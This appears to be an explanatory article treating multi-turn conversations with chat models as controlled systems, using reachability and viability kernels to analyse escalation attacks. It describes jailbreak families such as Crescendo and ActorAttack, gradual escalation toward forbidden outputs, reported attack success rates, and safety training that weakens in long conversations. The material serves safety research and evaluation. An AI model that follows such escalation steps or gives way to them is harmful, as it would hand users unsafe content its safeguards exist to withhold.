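# Reachability analysis of multi-turn conversations that steer language models toward unsafe outputs

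## Multi-turn steering and the idea of a controlled system

Reachability analysis is a part of control theory, the mathematics of systems that somebody steers. It works out which states a system can reach from its current state, given what the person steering it can do. Engineers use it to check, for example, whether two aircraft on given courses can still avoid each other. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same idea to chat assistants built on language models. An assistant that refuses a forbidden request will sometimes answer it at the end of a longer conversation. Reachability analysis treats that conversation as a system that the user steers one message at a time.

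### What the model reads at each turn

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. The model's parameters do not change during a chat, so anything earlier in the chat can affect a reply only through the text the model receives.

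A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The transcript is everything said so far, and all of it normally goes back into the model before each reply. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history every time. In the guide's example, the first request contains only a greeting and comes to 12 input tokens. The second contains that greeting, the model's reply and a new question, and comes to 30. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies also offer to store the history so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, though OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

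The model writes half of the transcript, and its earlier replies can cause errors in later ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code using one data-plotting method and three turns later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the transcript, the model wrote correct code. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces at least 70% of the multi-turn errors it examined to the model's previous replies. In those conversations, the same model usually succeeded when it got all the information at once.

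A model's earlier replies affect some of its later replies more than others. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn chats as self-contained, meaning the model could answer them without any history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own past mistakes, but that Qwen3 models did not do so when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This evidence concerns ordinary errors rather than safety, but it establishes that a model's earlier replies are among the causes of its later ones, and the rest of the analysis depends on that mechanism.

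### Refusals and indirect routes

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and many add further safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training the Fable 5 model to decline dangerous requests and also running classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block replies when they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task. A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a training method called safe completions, in which the model may give a partial or high-level answer that leaves out the unsafe detail.

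A harmless example shows how a conversation can lead to an output that a direct request would not produce. Suppose a user wants a letter to the neighbours about a blocked drain, written as if to an old friend. When the user asks for this directly, the model writes something only slightly less formal than an official letter. The user starts again and asks for an ordinary formal letter, then for contractions, then for shorter sentences, then for a joke about the smell. Each edit is small and applies to the model's previous reply, which is already in the transcript. At the fifth turn the user asks for "another one like that, for the landlord" and gets a chatty letter, even though this message doesn't mention tone.

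Such a route may not exist. In *Controllable AI*, a tutorial that describes language models in terms of control theory, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) report measurements of the formality case for Gemma3-4B, a small open model. After five turns of corrections, the levels of formality attainable from at least nine in ten starting prompts covered barely half of the range, so some requests for a change of style did not produce the result the user wanted.

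When harmfulness rather than tone changes step by step, the conversation is an escalation attack, which approaches a forbidden request through milder ones. Safeguards can also weaken without an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

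A long conversation history can steer a model toward safe outputs as well as unsafe ones, and how far it does so depends on what the history contains. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training models to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later, ordinary-looking request. In the company's internal tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

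### From a car to a conversation

A controlled dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to some rule, partly in response to choices that somebody makes. A car will do as an example. Its *state* is whatever one must know now to predict how it can continue. Position alone is not enough, since a parked car ten metres from a wall is in a very different situation from one doing 100 km/h at the same spot, so the state has to include speed as well. The *input* is what the driver does with the pedals and the wheel. The *transition rule* is the mechanics that turn the present state and input into the state a moment later. The *output* is what an observer measures, such as the reading on the speedometer. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $u_t$ for the input and $y_t$ for the output:

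$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = g(s_t).$$

A dialogue has the same parts.

| Term | Car | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed and direction | The transcript |
| Input | Pedals and steering wheel | The user's next message |
| Transition rule | Mechanics of the car and road | The model produces a reply, and the new text joins the transcript |
| Output | Speedometer reading | Some measurement of the reply, such as its formality or whether it is unsafe |

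Amo Alonso and Pavone write this with a separate symbol for the reply. At exchange $n$ the model receives the context $c_n$ and produces the reply $a_n = \Phi(c_n)$, where $\Phi$ is one complete run of the model. The user then adds a message $\iota_n$, and the next context is $c_{n+1} = \psi(c_n, a_n, \iota_n)$. In a plain chat, $\psi$ only joins the three texts end to end. A readout $\zeta_n = \Gamma(a_n)$ extracts the one feature of interest from the reply. If that feature is safety, $\Gamma$ might return 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise.

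A conversation fits the idea of a controlled system only loosely in places. A chat model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same transcript in many ways, whereas a car does nearly the same thing each time the driver repeats a manoeuvre. It is also debatable whether the transcript is the right state. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) attributes safety behaviour to a hidden internal state and treats the dialogue history as an observable proxy for it. The available inputs also depend on who is typing. Anthropic's interface lets a developer write the model's side of the history as well as the user's, while someone in an ordinary chat window can write only the user's.

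The framing has spread nonetheless. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) and *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) were early attempts to define what it would mean for a prompt to control a language model. By 2026 there was enough work for a survey, *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), which covers both the use of control theory on language models and the use of language models in control, including to design controllers.

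### Whether an answer can be forced, and how often attacks work

The central question is this: from which points in a conversation can a determined user force an unsafe answer, whatever route the user takes?

Most safety testing answers a different one. Testers take a list of harmful goals and run a known attack on each. A judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, then scores whether the replies are unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the attack obtained at least one reply that the judge called unsafe. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that this is a fraction of goals and not of replies, so more attempts push it up even if the attack gets no better. (A jailbreak is any technique for getting past a model's safeguards.) If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least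 one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They found that 31 of 50 final replies from one model had merely translated the request back into English. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show that success rates also vary substantially with attack settings such as the number of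 conversation rounds, and argue that a figure for one configuration cannot characterise the threat.

Better judges and fuller reporting would fix much of this, but the central question would remain open, because a failed attack does not show that no attack exists. Suppose a speed limiter cuts a car's fuel at 120 km/h. A hundred test drivers could floor the pedal on a level road without exceeding the limit, yet the car could still exceed it by rolling down a long hill. To certify the limiter, an engineer has to determine whether *any* combination of road and pedal lets the car go faster than 120 km/h.

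*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a set of language model defences that had reported attack success rates near zero on fixed tests, but attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. A milder case followed the release of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The bypass was narrow, and Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. The company nonetheless expects someone will eventually find a universal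 jailbreak, and it considers full robustness probably impossible for any model.

One real success proves that a route to an unsafe output exists, but even many failures are much weaker evidence that there is no route. *What's the Magic Word?* therefore treats the outputs reached with prompts that experimenters discover as a lower bound on what a model can reach, and the true set may be much larger. The 31 back-translations don't count as successes, because they got past a list of refusal phrases without reaching anything unsafe.

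Randomness complicates what it means to "force" an unsafe answer. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2-7B, an older open model, each of the 50 requests 100 times, unaltered and at an ordinary randomness setting. For half of the requests, the stricter judge found at least one successful reply, even though nobody had steered the model. *Taming AI Bots* observes that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. If any chance at all counted, every unsafe answer would be reachable from any point in any conversation, so asking whether one is reachable would be pointless. Researchers therefore have to specify how probable the unsafe answer must be and how many attempts the user gets. *Taming AI Bots* requires a probability close to one.

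### Tokens, turns and whole conversations

How large is one step of the system? Amo Alonso and Pavone use a short dialogue to show that there are several answers. A user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, the model asks whether morning or afternoon would suit, and the user replies. From the user's side that first exchange is one step. For the model it was eleven, since each token of the reply required a separate run with all the earlier tokens already fixed. (Amo Alonso and Pavone go finer still and also follow the computation through the model's layers within a single run.)

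At the scale of tokens, the state is the text so far and each step adds one token. *What's the Magic Word?* uses this scale. It treats the tokens of a prompt as the control input and studies whether some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce a given output. It assumes that the model always picks the most likely next token, so the system is deterministic. Anyone who has the model's parameters fully knows the transition rule at this scale, but even a short conversation takes many steps. Five turns with replies of 300 tokens take 1,500 steps for the model's side alone, although the user makes only five choices.

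Turn-level analysis follows those five choices. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) defines a rule that determines the next state from the current state, the user's message and the model's reply. It labels every state safe or unsafe and, for each state, considers the lowest probability of staying safe over all messages in a permitted set. There are few steps at this scale, but each input is an entire message, and there are far too many possible messages to try them all.

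A whole conversation can also count as a single trial. The attack success rate of a multi-turn attack is calculated this way, with one verdict per goal regardless of how many turns the attack took. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe another approach at this scale for the formality example, which runs many complete dialogues and records where they end. This approach needs no access to the model's internals, but the conclusions it can support depend on which dialogues the experimenters sampled.

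Reachability analysis may need to look beyond a single conversation. In May 2026 OpenAI described giving ChatGPT short "safety summaries", notes about serious warning signs in earlier chats that the model can use in later ones. If a user has such a note, an analysis that starts a new chat from a blank transcript has the wrong initial state.

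## Reachable sets and viability kernels, defined on a small example

Saying that a user can "force" an unsafe answer could mean that some conversation leads to one, or that the user can get one even when the assistant does its best to prevent it. Viability theory and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability distinguish these meanings. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, studies the states from which a system can stay within given limits. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives each state a number that measures how close the system will come to failure. Both were developed for systems that change continuously, but their definitions also work for a conversation that advances turn by turn.

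### A conversation with five states

A toy conversation with five states is small enough to work through by hand:

- A, neutral: nothing sensitive has come up.
- B, sensitive background: the model has given general information on a sensitive subject.
- C, close to the limit: one more step would be too much.
- R, refused: the model has refused and the conversation is over.
- U, unsafe: the model has given an unsafe answer.

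At each turn the user can ease off, press on a little, or ask outright for the forbidden thing. For now the model always goes along with the first two moves and refuses the third.

| State now | User eases off | User presses on | User asks outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | R |
| B | A | C | R |
| C | B | U | R |
| R | R | R | R |
| U | U | U | U |

A user who asks outright in any of the three open states gets a refusal. A user who starts in A and presses on three times gets the unsafe answer, which is a simple example of an escalation attack. No transition leads out of U, because the model cannot retract what it has written. The safe set, $K$, consists of A, B, C and R.

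### Where the user can get to

The forward reachable set contains every state that some sequence of inputs produces from a given start $s_0$ within the horizon $N$:

$$\text{Reach}_N(s_0)=\{\,s:\ \exists\, n\le N,\ \exists\, u_0,\dots,u_{n-1}\ \text{such that}\ s_n=s\,\}.$$

Both quantifiers are "there exists". Starting from A, the user can reach A, B or R within one turn. A second turn adds C, and a third adds U.

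The phrase "within the horizon" matters because the states a system can occupy exactly at the end of a period can differ from those it can occupy at any time up to then. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), makes this distinction and calls the second set a tube. In the toy conversation, a user who starts in B can be in A, C or R exactly one turn later, but not in B. Safety analysis needs the tube because an unsafe answer in turn two does harm even if the conversation has moved on to gardening by turn five.

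The backward reachable set starts from the other end. It contains the states from which some sequence of inputs leads out of the safe set:

$$\text{Back}_N=\{\,s_0:\ \exists\, n\le N,\ \exists\, u_0,\dots,u_{n-1}\ \text{such that}\ s_n\notin K\,\}.$$

With no turns left, the backward reachable set contains only U. One turn adds C, two turns add B, and three turns add A. R is never added. This calculation covers every starting state, whereas a forward calculation covers only one. The result depends on the horizon, since an analyst who looked only two turns ahead would leave A out of the set.

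Readers of the control literature need to check whose inputs a definition refers to. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), a paper on robots, also uses the term "backward reachable set", but for the states from which the system ends in failure under *any* policy. The inputs there come from the robot's own controller, which is designed to avoid failure. If the toy user also tried to avoid failure, the set would shrink to U alone.

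### One safe continuation, or all of them

In lecture notes on viability theory, Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, calls a set viable if at least one path from each of its points stays inside it, and invariant if all paths do. The viability kernel of $K$ is the largest viable set inside $K$, and the invariance kernel is the largest invariant one. Written out for a conversation:

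$$\text{Viab}(K)=\{\,s_0:\ \exists\, u_0,u_1,\dots\ \ \forall n:\ s_n\in K\,\}$$

$$\text{Inv}(K)=\{\,s_0:\ \forall\, u_0,u_1,\dots\ \ \forall n:\ s_n\in K\,\}$$

The two can differ only when some state has more than one possible future. Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, model this by giving the system a set of permitted directions at each point. The toy user's three moves are such a set.

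A state can be safe now and still lie outside the viability kernel. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 km/h has not crashed yet, but braking cannot stop it in time. Such states can be in the majority. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, computed the kernel for miniature race cars and found that it contained only about 35% of the on-track combinations of position, heading and speed they checked. From the rest, the car would leave the track whatever the driver did.

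The toy conversation has no safe state from which an unsafe output is unavoidable. From C the user can ease off to B, then to A, and stay there, so A, B, C and R all belong to the viability kernel. Because the user controls the inputs, this shows only that a cooperative user *could* keep the conversation safe. It doesn't show that the assistant is secure against an attacker, who won't ease off.

Security depends on the invariance kernel, the set of states from which the conversation stays safe whatever the user does. Here it contains only R, because every other safe state belongs to the backward reachable set for three turns. In general, the invariance kernel is what remains after removing every state from which the user can reach an unsafe one in any number of turns.

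### Finding the kernels by elimination

Nobody can check every endless sequence of inputs, even with five states. The standard algorithm avoids this by looking one turn ahead, again and again. Start with $K^0=K$, the states that are safe now. In each round, keep only the states from which the next state can stay in the surviving set:

$$K^{n+1}=\{\,s\in K^n:\ \exists u,\ f(s,u)\in K^n\,\}.$$

The procedure stops when a round removes no states. Liniger and Lygeros give this procedure for the viability kernel. Replacing $\exists u$ with $\forall u$ gives the invariance kernel. Tsiokos (2026) points out in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* that, with finitely many states, elimination stops removing states after at most as many rounds as there are states. The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set that another round would leave unchanged.

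For the viability kernel of the toy conversation, the first round removes nothing, because every state has a safe move. The invariance kernel takes longer:

1. C goes, because pressing on leads to U.
2. B goes, because pressing on leads to C.
3. A goes, because pressing on leads to B.
4. Nothing changes, and R is left.

C was the only state next to danger, but it made two more states unsafe. An analyst who stopped after round two would still have A wrongly listed as safe. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009), which applies the same mathematics to natural resources, describes how the sets shrink towards the viability kernel from above, so an unfinished calculation may include too much. It also gives a more cautious method, since any set that passes the one-turn test on its own lies inside the kernel, even if it is not the largest such set. Both facts also hold for the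 invariance kernel, so verifying a small closed set of conversation states gives a guarantee for those states without computing the rest.

### Safety margins instead of yes and no

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces membership in a set with a number. Give each state a margin $h(s)$, positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. In the toy conversation, let the margin be 3 for A and R, 2 for B, 1 for C and −1 for U. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin still to come, counting the present one. The worst moment is either now or later, which gives the recursion

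$$V(s)=\min\bigl(h(s),\ \text{the value of the next state}\bigr).$$

The next state depends on who is choosing and what they want. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai put $\max_a V(f(s,a))$ there, because the robot's controller picks the action $a$ that keeps the margin large. A cooperative user would do the same, and every state would then keep its own margin as its value. An attacker picks the minimum instead:

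$$V(s)=\min\bigl(h(s),\ \min_u V(f(s,u))\bigr).$$

Starting from $V_0=h$ and applying the attacker's version once for each turn gives these numbers.

| Turns ahead | A | B | C | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The states with negative values in each row are exactly the backward reachable set for that number of turns. A state's value falls before it turns negative, so a drop is also an early warning. After one turn, A's value is still positive but has fallen from 3 to 2.

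The starting point of the calculation matters because the recursion can have more than one solution. For R, the recursion only requires that $V(R)=\min(3,V(R))$, which is true of any number up to 3. The correct value is the largest solution, which the calculation finds by starting from $h$ and working down.

*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists five tasks that the method handles, including avoiding a bad set, reaching a target by a deadline, and reaching it while avoiding something else on the way. For each task, a positive value means the controller can complete it against the worst disturbance, and a negative value means the disturbance can prevent it. The paper's result does not settle which is true when the value is exactly zero.

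The sizes of these numbers are less reliable in a conversation than in a car. A car's distance to a wall is measured in metres, but someone had to decide that B is twice as far from trouble as C. That decision affects the early warning but not the kernels, which would be the same for any margin with the right signs. For larger systems, engineers compute $V$ on a grid, which quickly requires a lot of computation, or train a neural network to approximate it.

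### A defender who can choose the reply

So far the model has reacted mechanically. We now add a defender, either the model itself or a safeguard around it, that chooses the reply whenever the user presses on. The defender can answer, redirect the user to something milder, or refuse.

| State when the user presses on | Defender answers | Defender redirects | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | R |
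| B | C | B | R |
| C | U | U | R |

Redirecting prevents the user from making progress in A and B. In C, the user already has so much information that even redirecting gives away the rest. As before, the user can always ease off, and the defender always refuses an outright request.

The discriminating kernel contains the states from which the defender can keep the conversation safe whatever the user does. It is the largest set $D$ inside $K$ that satisfies

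$$\forall s\in D\ \ \forall u\ \ \exists d:\ g(s,u,d)\in D,$$

where $u$ is the user's message, $d$ is the defender's reply and $g$ gives the next state. The elimination algorithm works as before with this condition as its test. The recursion for $V$ now contains $\min_u\max_d$, since the user tries to shrink the margin and the defender then tries to preserve it.

Suppose first that the defender may answer or redirect but not refuse a user who presses on. The first round removes C because both replies lead to U. The second round keeps B, because redirecting leaves the conversation in B, and A also remains. The discriminating kernel is therefore {A, B, R}.

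| Who chooses | Value of A | B | C | R | U | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperative user | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | Viability: A, B, C, R |
| An attacker, against fixed replies | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | Invariance: R |
| An attacker, against a defender who may answer or redirect | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | Discriminating: A, B, R |

The last two rows differ in the defender they describe. A discriminating kernel describes the best defender that the available replies allow, but a deployed model is one particular defender and may be a poor one. Once the model's way of replying is fixed, only the user has choices left, so the relevant set is the model's invariance kernel. For the mechanical model from the start of the example, this kernel contains only R. With a better choice of replies, it would also contain A and B.

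### Why refusing everything is not a solution

If the defender can refuse in any state, it can refuse in C when the user presses on. C then enters the discriminating kernel, which grows to A, B, C and R, the whole safe set. This follows without calculation, because if refusing always leads to a safe state that stays safe, every safe state passes the one-turn test, for any model and any attacker. In that case, the kernel doesn't show how hard the assistant is to attack.

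La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a version of this for a multi-turn game between an attacker and a defender. A defender that always refuses achieves the best possible worst-case safety but helps no one. They therefore propose choosing, among the defenders that never fail, the one with the greatest worst-case helpfulness.

In the toy conversation, a usefulness requirement restricts which replies the defender may give to a user who presses on.

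| Requirement | Discriminating kernel |
|---|---|
| None: the defender may refuse anywhere | A, B, C, R |
| Answer in A and B; may refuse in C | A, B, C, R |
| Answer or redirect, never refuse | A, B, R |
| Always answer | R |

The second rule gives honest users their background information and lets attackers get no further than C, but it works only if the defender can tell the states apart. In all three open states, the defender sees the same message, in which the user presses on. La Malfa and colleagues call this an ambiguous fragment, a message that deserves an answer in one conversation and completes a harmful whole in another. They prove that if one exists, a defender who sees only the latest message cannot guarantee both zero failures and any helpfulness in the honest case, because it must treat the two cases alike. Even a defender who tracks the state perfectly will refuse honest users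 in C.

Control theory has a ready-made form for "be useful and stay safe". Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, define the reach-avoid set as the states from which some policy reaches a target without passing through failure:

$$\exists\,\text{policy}\ \ \exists\, T:\ \ s_T\in\text{target}\ \ \text{and}\ \ \forall t\le T,\ s_t\notin\text{failure}.$$

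Aubin's viable-capture basin is the same idea. Suppose the target is B, where the user has the background information. A defender that always refuses fails the requirement, because every user who keeps asking at A ends up in R.

This definition needs care when applied to conversations because it doesn't restrict what happens after the conversation reaches the target. The mechanical model also gets users to B safely, but it leaves an attacker two messages from U. For usefulness, it is enough that an honest user who cooperates can reach B ("there exists"), while safety requires *every* sequence of messages to stay out of U ("for all"). One defender policy must meet both requirements, so an analyst cannot compute a useful policy and a safe policy separately and claim to have both.

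In some systems, even refusing can be unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) study AI agents that act in the world, such as one driving a car towards an obstacle. If the agent refuses to steer, the car crashes. For such agents, they define the largest safe set as the states from which the AI has some policy that always avoids failure. This set can be smaller than the set of currently safe states, so it is informative even without a usefulness requirement. A plain chat assistant can avoid failure by refusing, so for it the definition must also require usefulness.

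### Who moves first

In the definition of the discriminating kernel, $\forall u$ comes before $\exists d$, so the defender may choose a different reply to each message. The reverse order, $\exists d\,\forall u$, would require one reply that works against every message the user might send. Liniger and Lygeros call this stricter version the "leadership kernel".

A small change to state B shows the difference. Suppose the user can press on to the left or right, and the defender has one redirection suited to each direction but, as before, can't refuse. The matching redirection keeps the conversation in B, and the wrong one lets it move to C. A defender who reads the message first can always pick the matching redirection, so B is safe. If the defender has to prepare the reply in advance, the user can go the other way, so B is no longer safe. Choosing at random doesn't make B safe either, because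 the user then reaches C with probability one half at each attempt.

Papers define the discriminating kernel differently. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) puts "for all disturbances" before "there exists an input". The quantifiers cover entire histories, so taken literally, the controller may know the entire future disturbance in advance. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) reverses the order, requiring a control that works for every disturbance. A turn-by-turn definition suits a chat, since the defender has seen the message it is answering but not the next one.

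The usual Hamilton–Jacobi convention gives the advantage to the disturbance. Bansal and colleagues let it respond at every instant to the controller's current action, but not to future ones. They explain that the disturbance need not actually react, because some possible disturbance will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee should cover that one. In a chat, the model replies after seeing the user's message, so an analysis that borrowed the convention unchanged would be too pessimistic about states like the modified B.

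Game theorists draw the same alternation of moves as a tree, with a branch for each possible message or reply. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a jailbreak dialogue this way, as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds after seeing it. The defender leads and the attacker follows. At the end, a jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and any other outcome gives both 0. Backward induction finds the best play by starting at the final positions, working out what the last mover would do, assigning that result to the position before, and repeating this back to the root. The recursion for $V$ works the same way, with safety margins in place of payoffs.

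The defender is called the leader because it chooses each reply in anticipation of the attacker's follow-up. It still sees each message before answering, starting with the attacker's opening message, so this is not the unfavourable order from the modified B. In this worst-case analysis, the defender also loses nothing by publishing its whole policy in advance, provided that the policy specifies a reply for every state and message. The disadvantage comes only from committing to a single reply before reading the message.

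Han and Zhu use their tree to warn about redirection. In their example, outright rejection is safe, while redirection avoids immediate failure but lets the attacker send a follow-up that builds on it. If the defender accepts the follow-up, the jailbreak succeeds a turn later. The warning is sound for a defender that makes mistakes, but for the perfect defender that backward induction assumes, redirecting is safe as long as it can still reject the follow-up. State C in the toy game is dangerous for a different reason, which is that the redirection itself reveals too much. Their payoffs also have the always-refuse problem, because the defender gets 0 for both a blocked conversation and a safe, useful one.

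*MAGIC* (2026) models red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) as a game of one prompt and one reply in which the attacker moves first. It requires the defender's reply to be the best one for every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would not normally send. For a single exchange, this has the same "for every message, there exists a reply" structure as the discriminating kernel.

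### Chance, retries and thresholds

The toy model has been deterministic, but real replies vary from one run to the next. Suppose that pressing on works with probability 0.9 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.2 in C. A user who gets one try at each step reaches U with probability

$$0.9\times0.5\times0.2=0.09.$$

That 9% assumes that any failure ends the attempt. Now suppose the user can undo a failed step and try it again, with ten attempts in all. If $P_n(s)$ is the probability of reaching U from $s$ with $n$ attempts left, $p_s$ is the chance that the step from $s$ works, and $s^+$ is the state it leads to, then

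$$P_n(s)=p_s\,P_{n-1}(s^+)+(1-p_s)\,P_{n-1}(s),$$

with $P_n(U)=1$, and $P_0(s)=0$ for every other state. Ten rounds of this give about 77% from A. The average number of attempts needed is $1/0.9+1/0.5+1/0.2$, or about 8.1, and the last step accounts for five of them.

A user who has to start again from A after every failure falls between these two cases, succeeding about 30% of the time with ten messages in all. The model is equally likely to comply at each step in all three cases, so the success rates of 9%, 30% and 77% differ only because of what happens after a failure.

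The retry calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that a failure changes nothing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models a contest between a defender and an adversary who each advance through stages, makes the same assumption and calls it memoryless. In a conversation, the assumption holds only if the failed exchange is removed from the transcript and no other record of it remains. If the refusal stays in the context, the next attempt may be more or less likely to succeed.

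Chance also affects the definitions. *Taming AI Bots* ascribes a non-zero probability to every meaningful sentence. This comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, though some programs discard unlikely tokens before they draw one. If each token of a 100-token reply had a probability of one in a million, the whole reply would still have a non-zero probability of $10^{-600}$.

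Tsiokos counts a move as safe only if every next state with non-zero probability is safe. For a model that can produce any text, this rule removes A, B and C from the kernel in the first round, because each has a tiny chance of leading directly to U. R stays in the kernel only if an ordinary program closes the conversation, rather than leaving the model to keep refusing.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty for software agents that choose actions by softmax. Its viability kernel requires avoiding failure with probability one, which such an agent cannot guarantee wherever an unsafe action is available. The paper therefore also defines a $\delta$-safe policy, which gives each action that would leave the kernel a probability of at most $\delta$. This limit is sensible for an agent with four possible moves, but it would be nearly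 worthless for a language model, because an unsafe answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways. A hundred thousand wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to 10%. The limit has to apply to the total probability of all unsafe replies, an alternative the paper also mentions.

A probabilistic backward reachable set therefore needs a threshold $p$ as well as a horizon $N$:

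$$\{\,s:\ \max_{\text{user's strategy}}\ \Pr(\text{U within } N \text{ turns, starting from } s)\ \ge\ p\,\}.$$

With ten turns and a threshold of 50%, A belongs to this set if the user can retry single steps, but not if every failure means starting again or if the first failure is final. With a threshold of 25%, A also belongs if every failure means starting again.

The horizon has to be finite here. If every turn carries at least some fixed chance of an unsafe reply, however small, a conversation that never ends will eventually produce one, so no state is safe forever. The threshold also has to be chosen by judgment, based on how bad the unsafe answer would be and how many people are trying to get it.

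## What escalation attacks have shown to be reachable

The five-state conversation came with a table of every move and its result, so elimination could find all the states from which an attacker wins. Nobody has such a table for a deployed chat model, but researchers have thousands of recorded attacks, and each one that ended in an unsafe answer fills in a small part of it.

### What a successful attack proves

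If a user starts from a blank transcript and gets an unsafe answer at the fifth turn, the blank transcript belongs to the backward reachable set for five turns. Each intermediate transcript belongs to the set for the number of turns remaining, so the transcript after turn three is in the set for two turns and the one after turn four is in the set for one. Later attacks can add to the states found this way but cannot remove any. These states are therefore a lower bound on the backward reachable set, with an unknown amount missing.

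Since any answer has some chance of appearing, the more useful claim is about probability. If $\pi$ is the attack's way of choosing messages, then

$$\max_{\text{user's strategy}}\Pr(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ turns})\ \ge\ \Pr_{\pi}(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ turns}).$$

If an attack obtains the unsafe answer in 60% of conversations from a given start, that start is in the probabilistic backward reachable set for every threshold up to 60%. A benchmark that runs each goal once cannot measure this rate, because 60% success over 100 goals could mean that 60 goals always succeed and 40 never do, or that every goal succeeds 60% of the time. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) comes closer, with 20 automated runs for each of ten goals. The target was a Llama model trained with circuit breakers, a method meant to interrupt harmful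 replies, but 54.2% of the runs still succeeded according to an automated scorer.

An attack's low success rate does not put an upper limit on how often other attacks could succeed. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) cites a case in which several automated single-turn attacks scored 0% against a defence called Cygnet, but people who talked to the defended model over several turns succeeded 70.4% of the time.

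The lower bound holds only if the answers really were unsafe, and judges can both flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated judges with human reviewers. On replies from a small DeepSeek model, Meta's Llama Guard classifier flagged 60.0% of the replies that the reviewers considered harmless. A GPT-based judge flagged none of those, but it agreed with the reviewers on only 13.4% of all replies because it missed most of the harmful ones. A judge's verdict on the same reply can also change when it is run again. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) re-ran one attack's built-in judge on the replies at which the attack had stopped and declared success. The second verdict met the attack's own standard in 92.0% of cases.

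### The main families of attack

Four families of attack recur in this literature. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, which opens with a general question and escalates gradually by building on the model's own replies. ActorAttack, from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), approaches a harmful goal through people and things connected with it. *X-Teaming* (2025) uses several language models together to plan and revise conversations. In human red-teaming, people hold the conversation themselves and adapt as they go.

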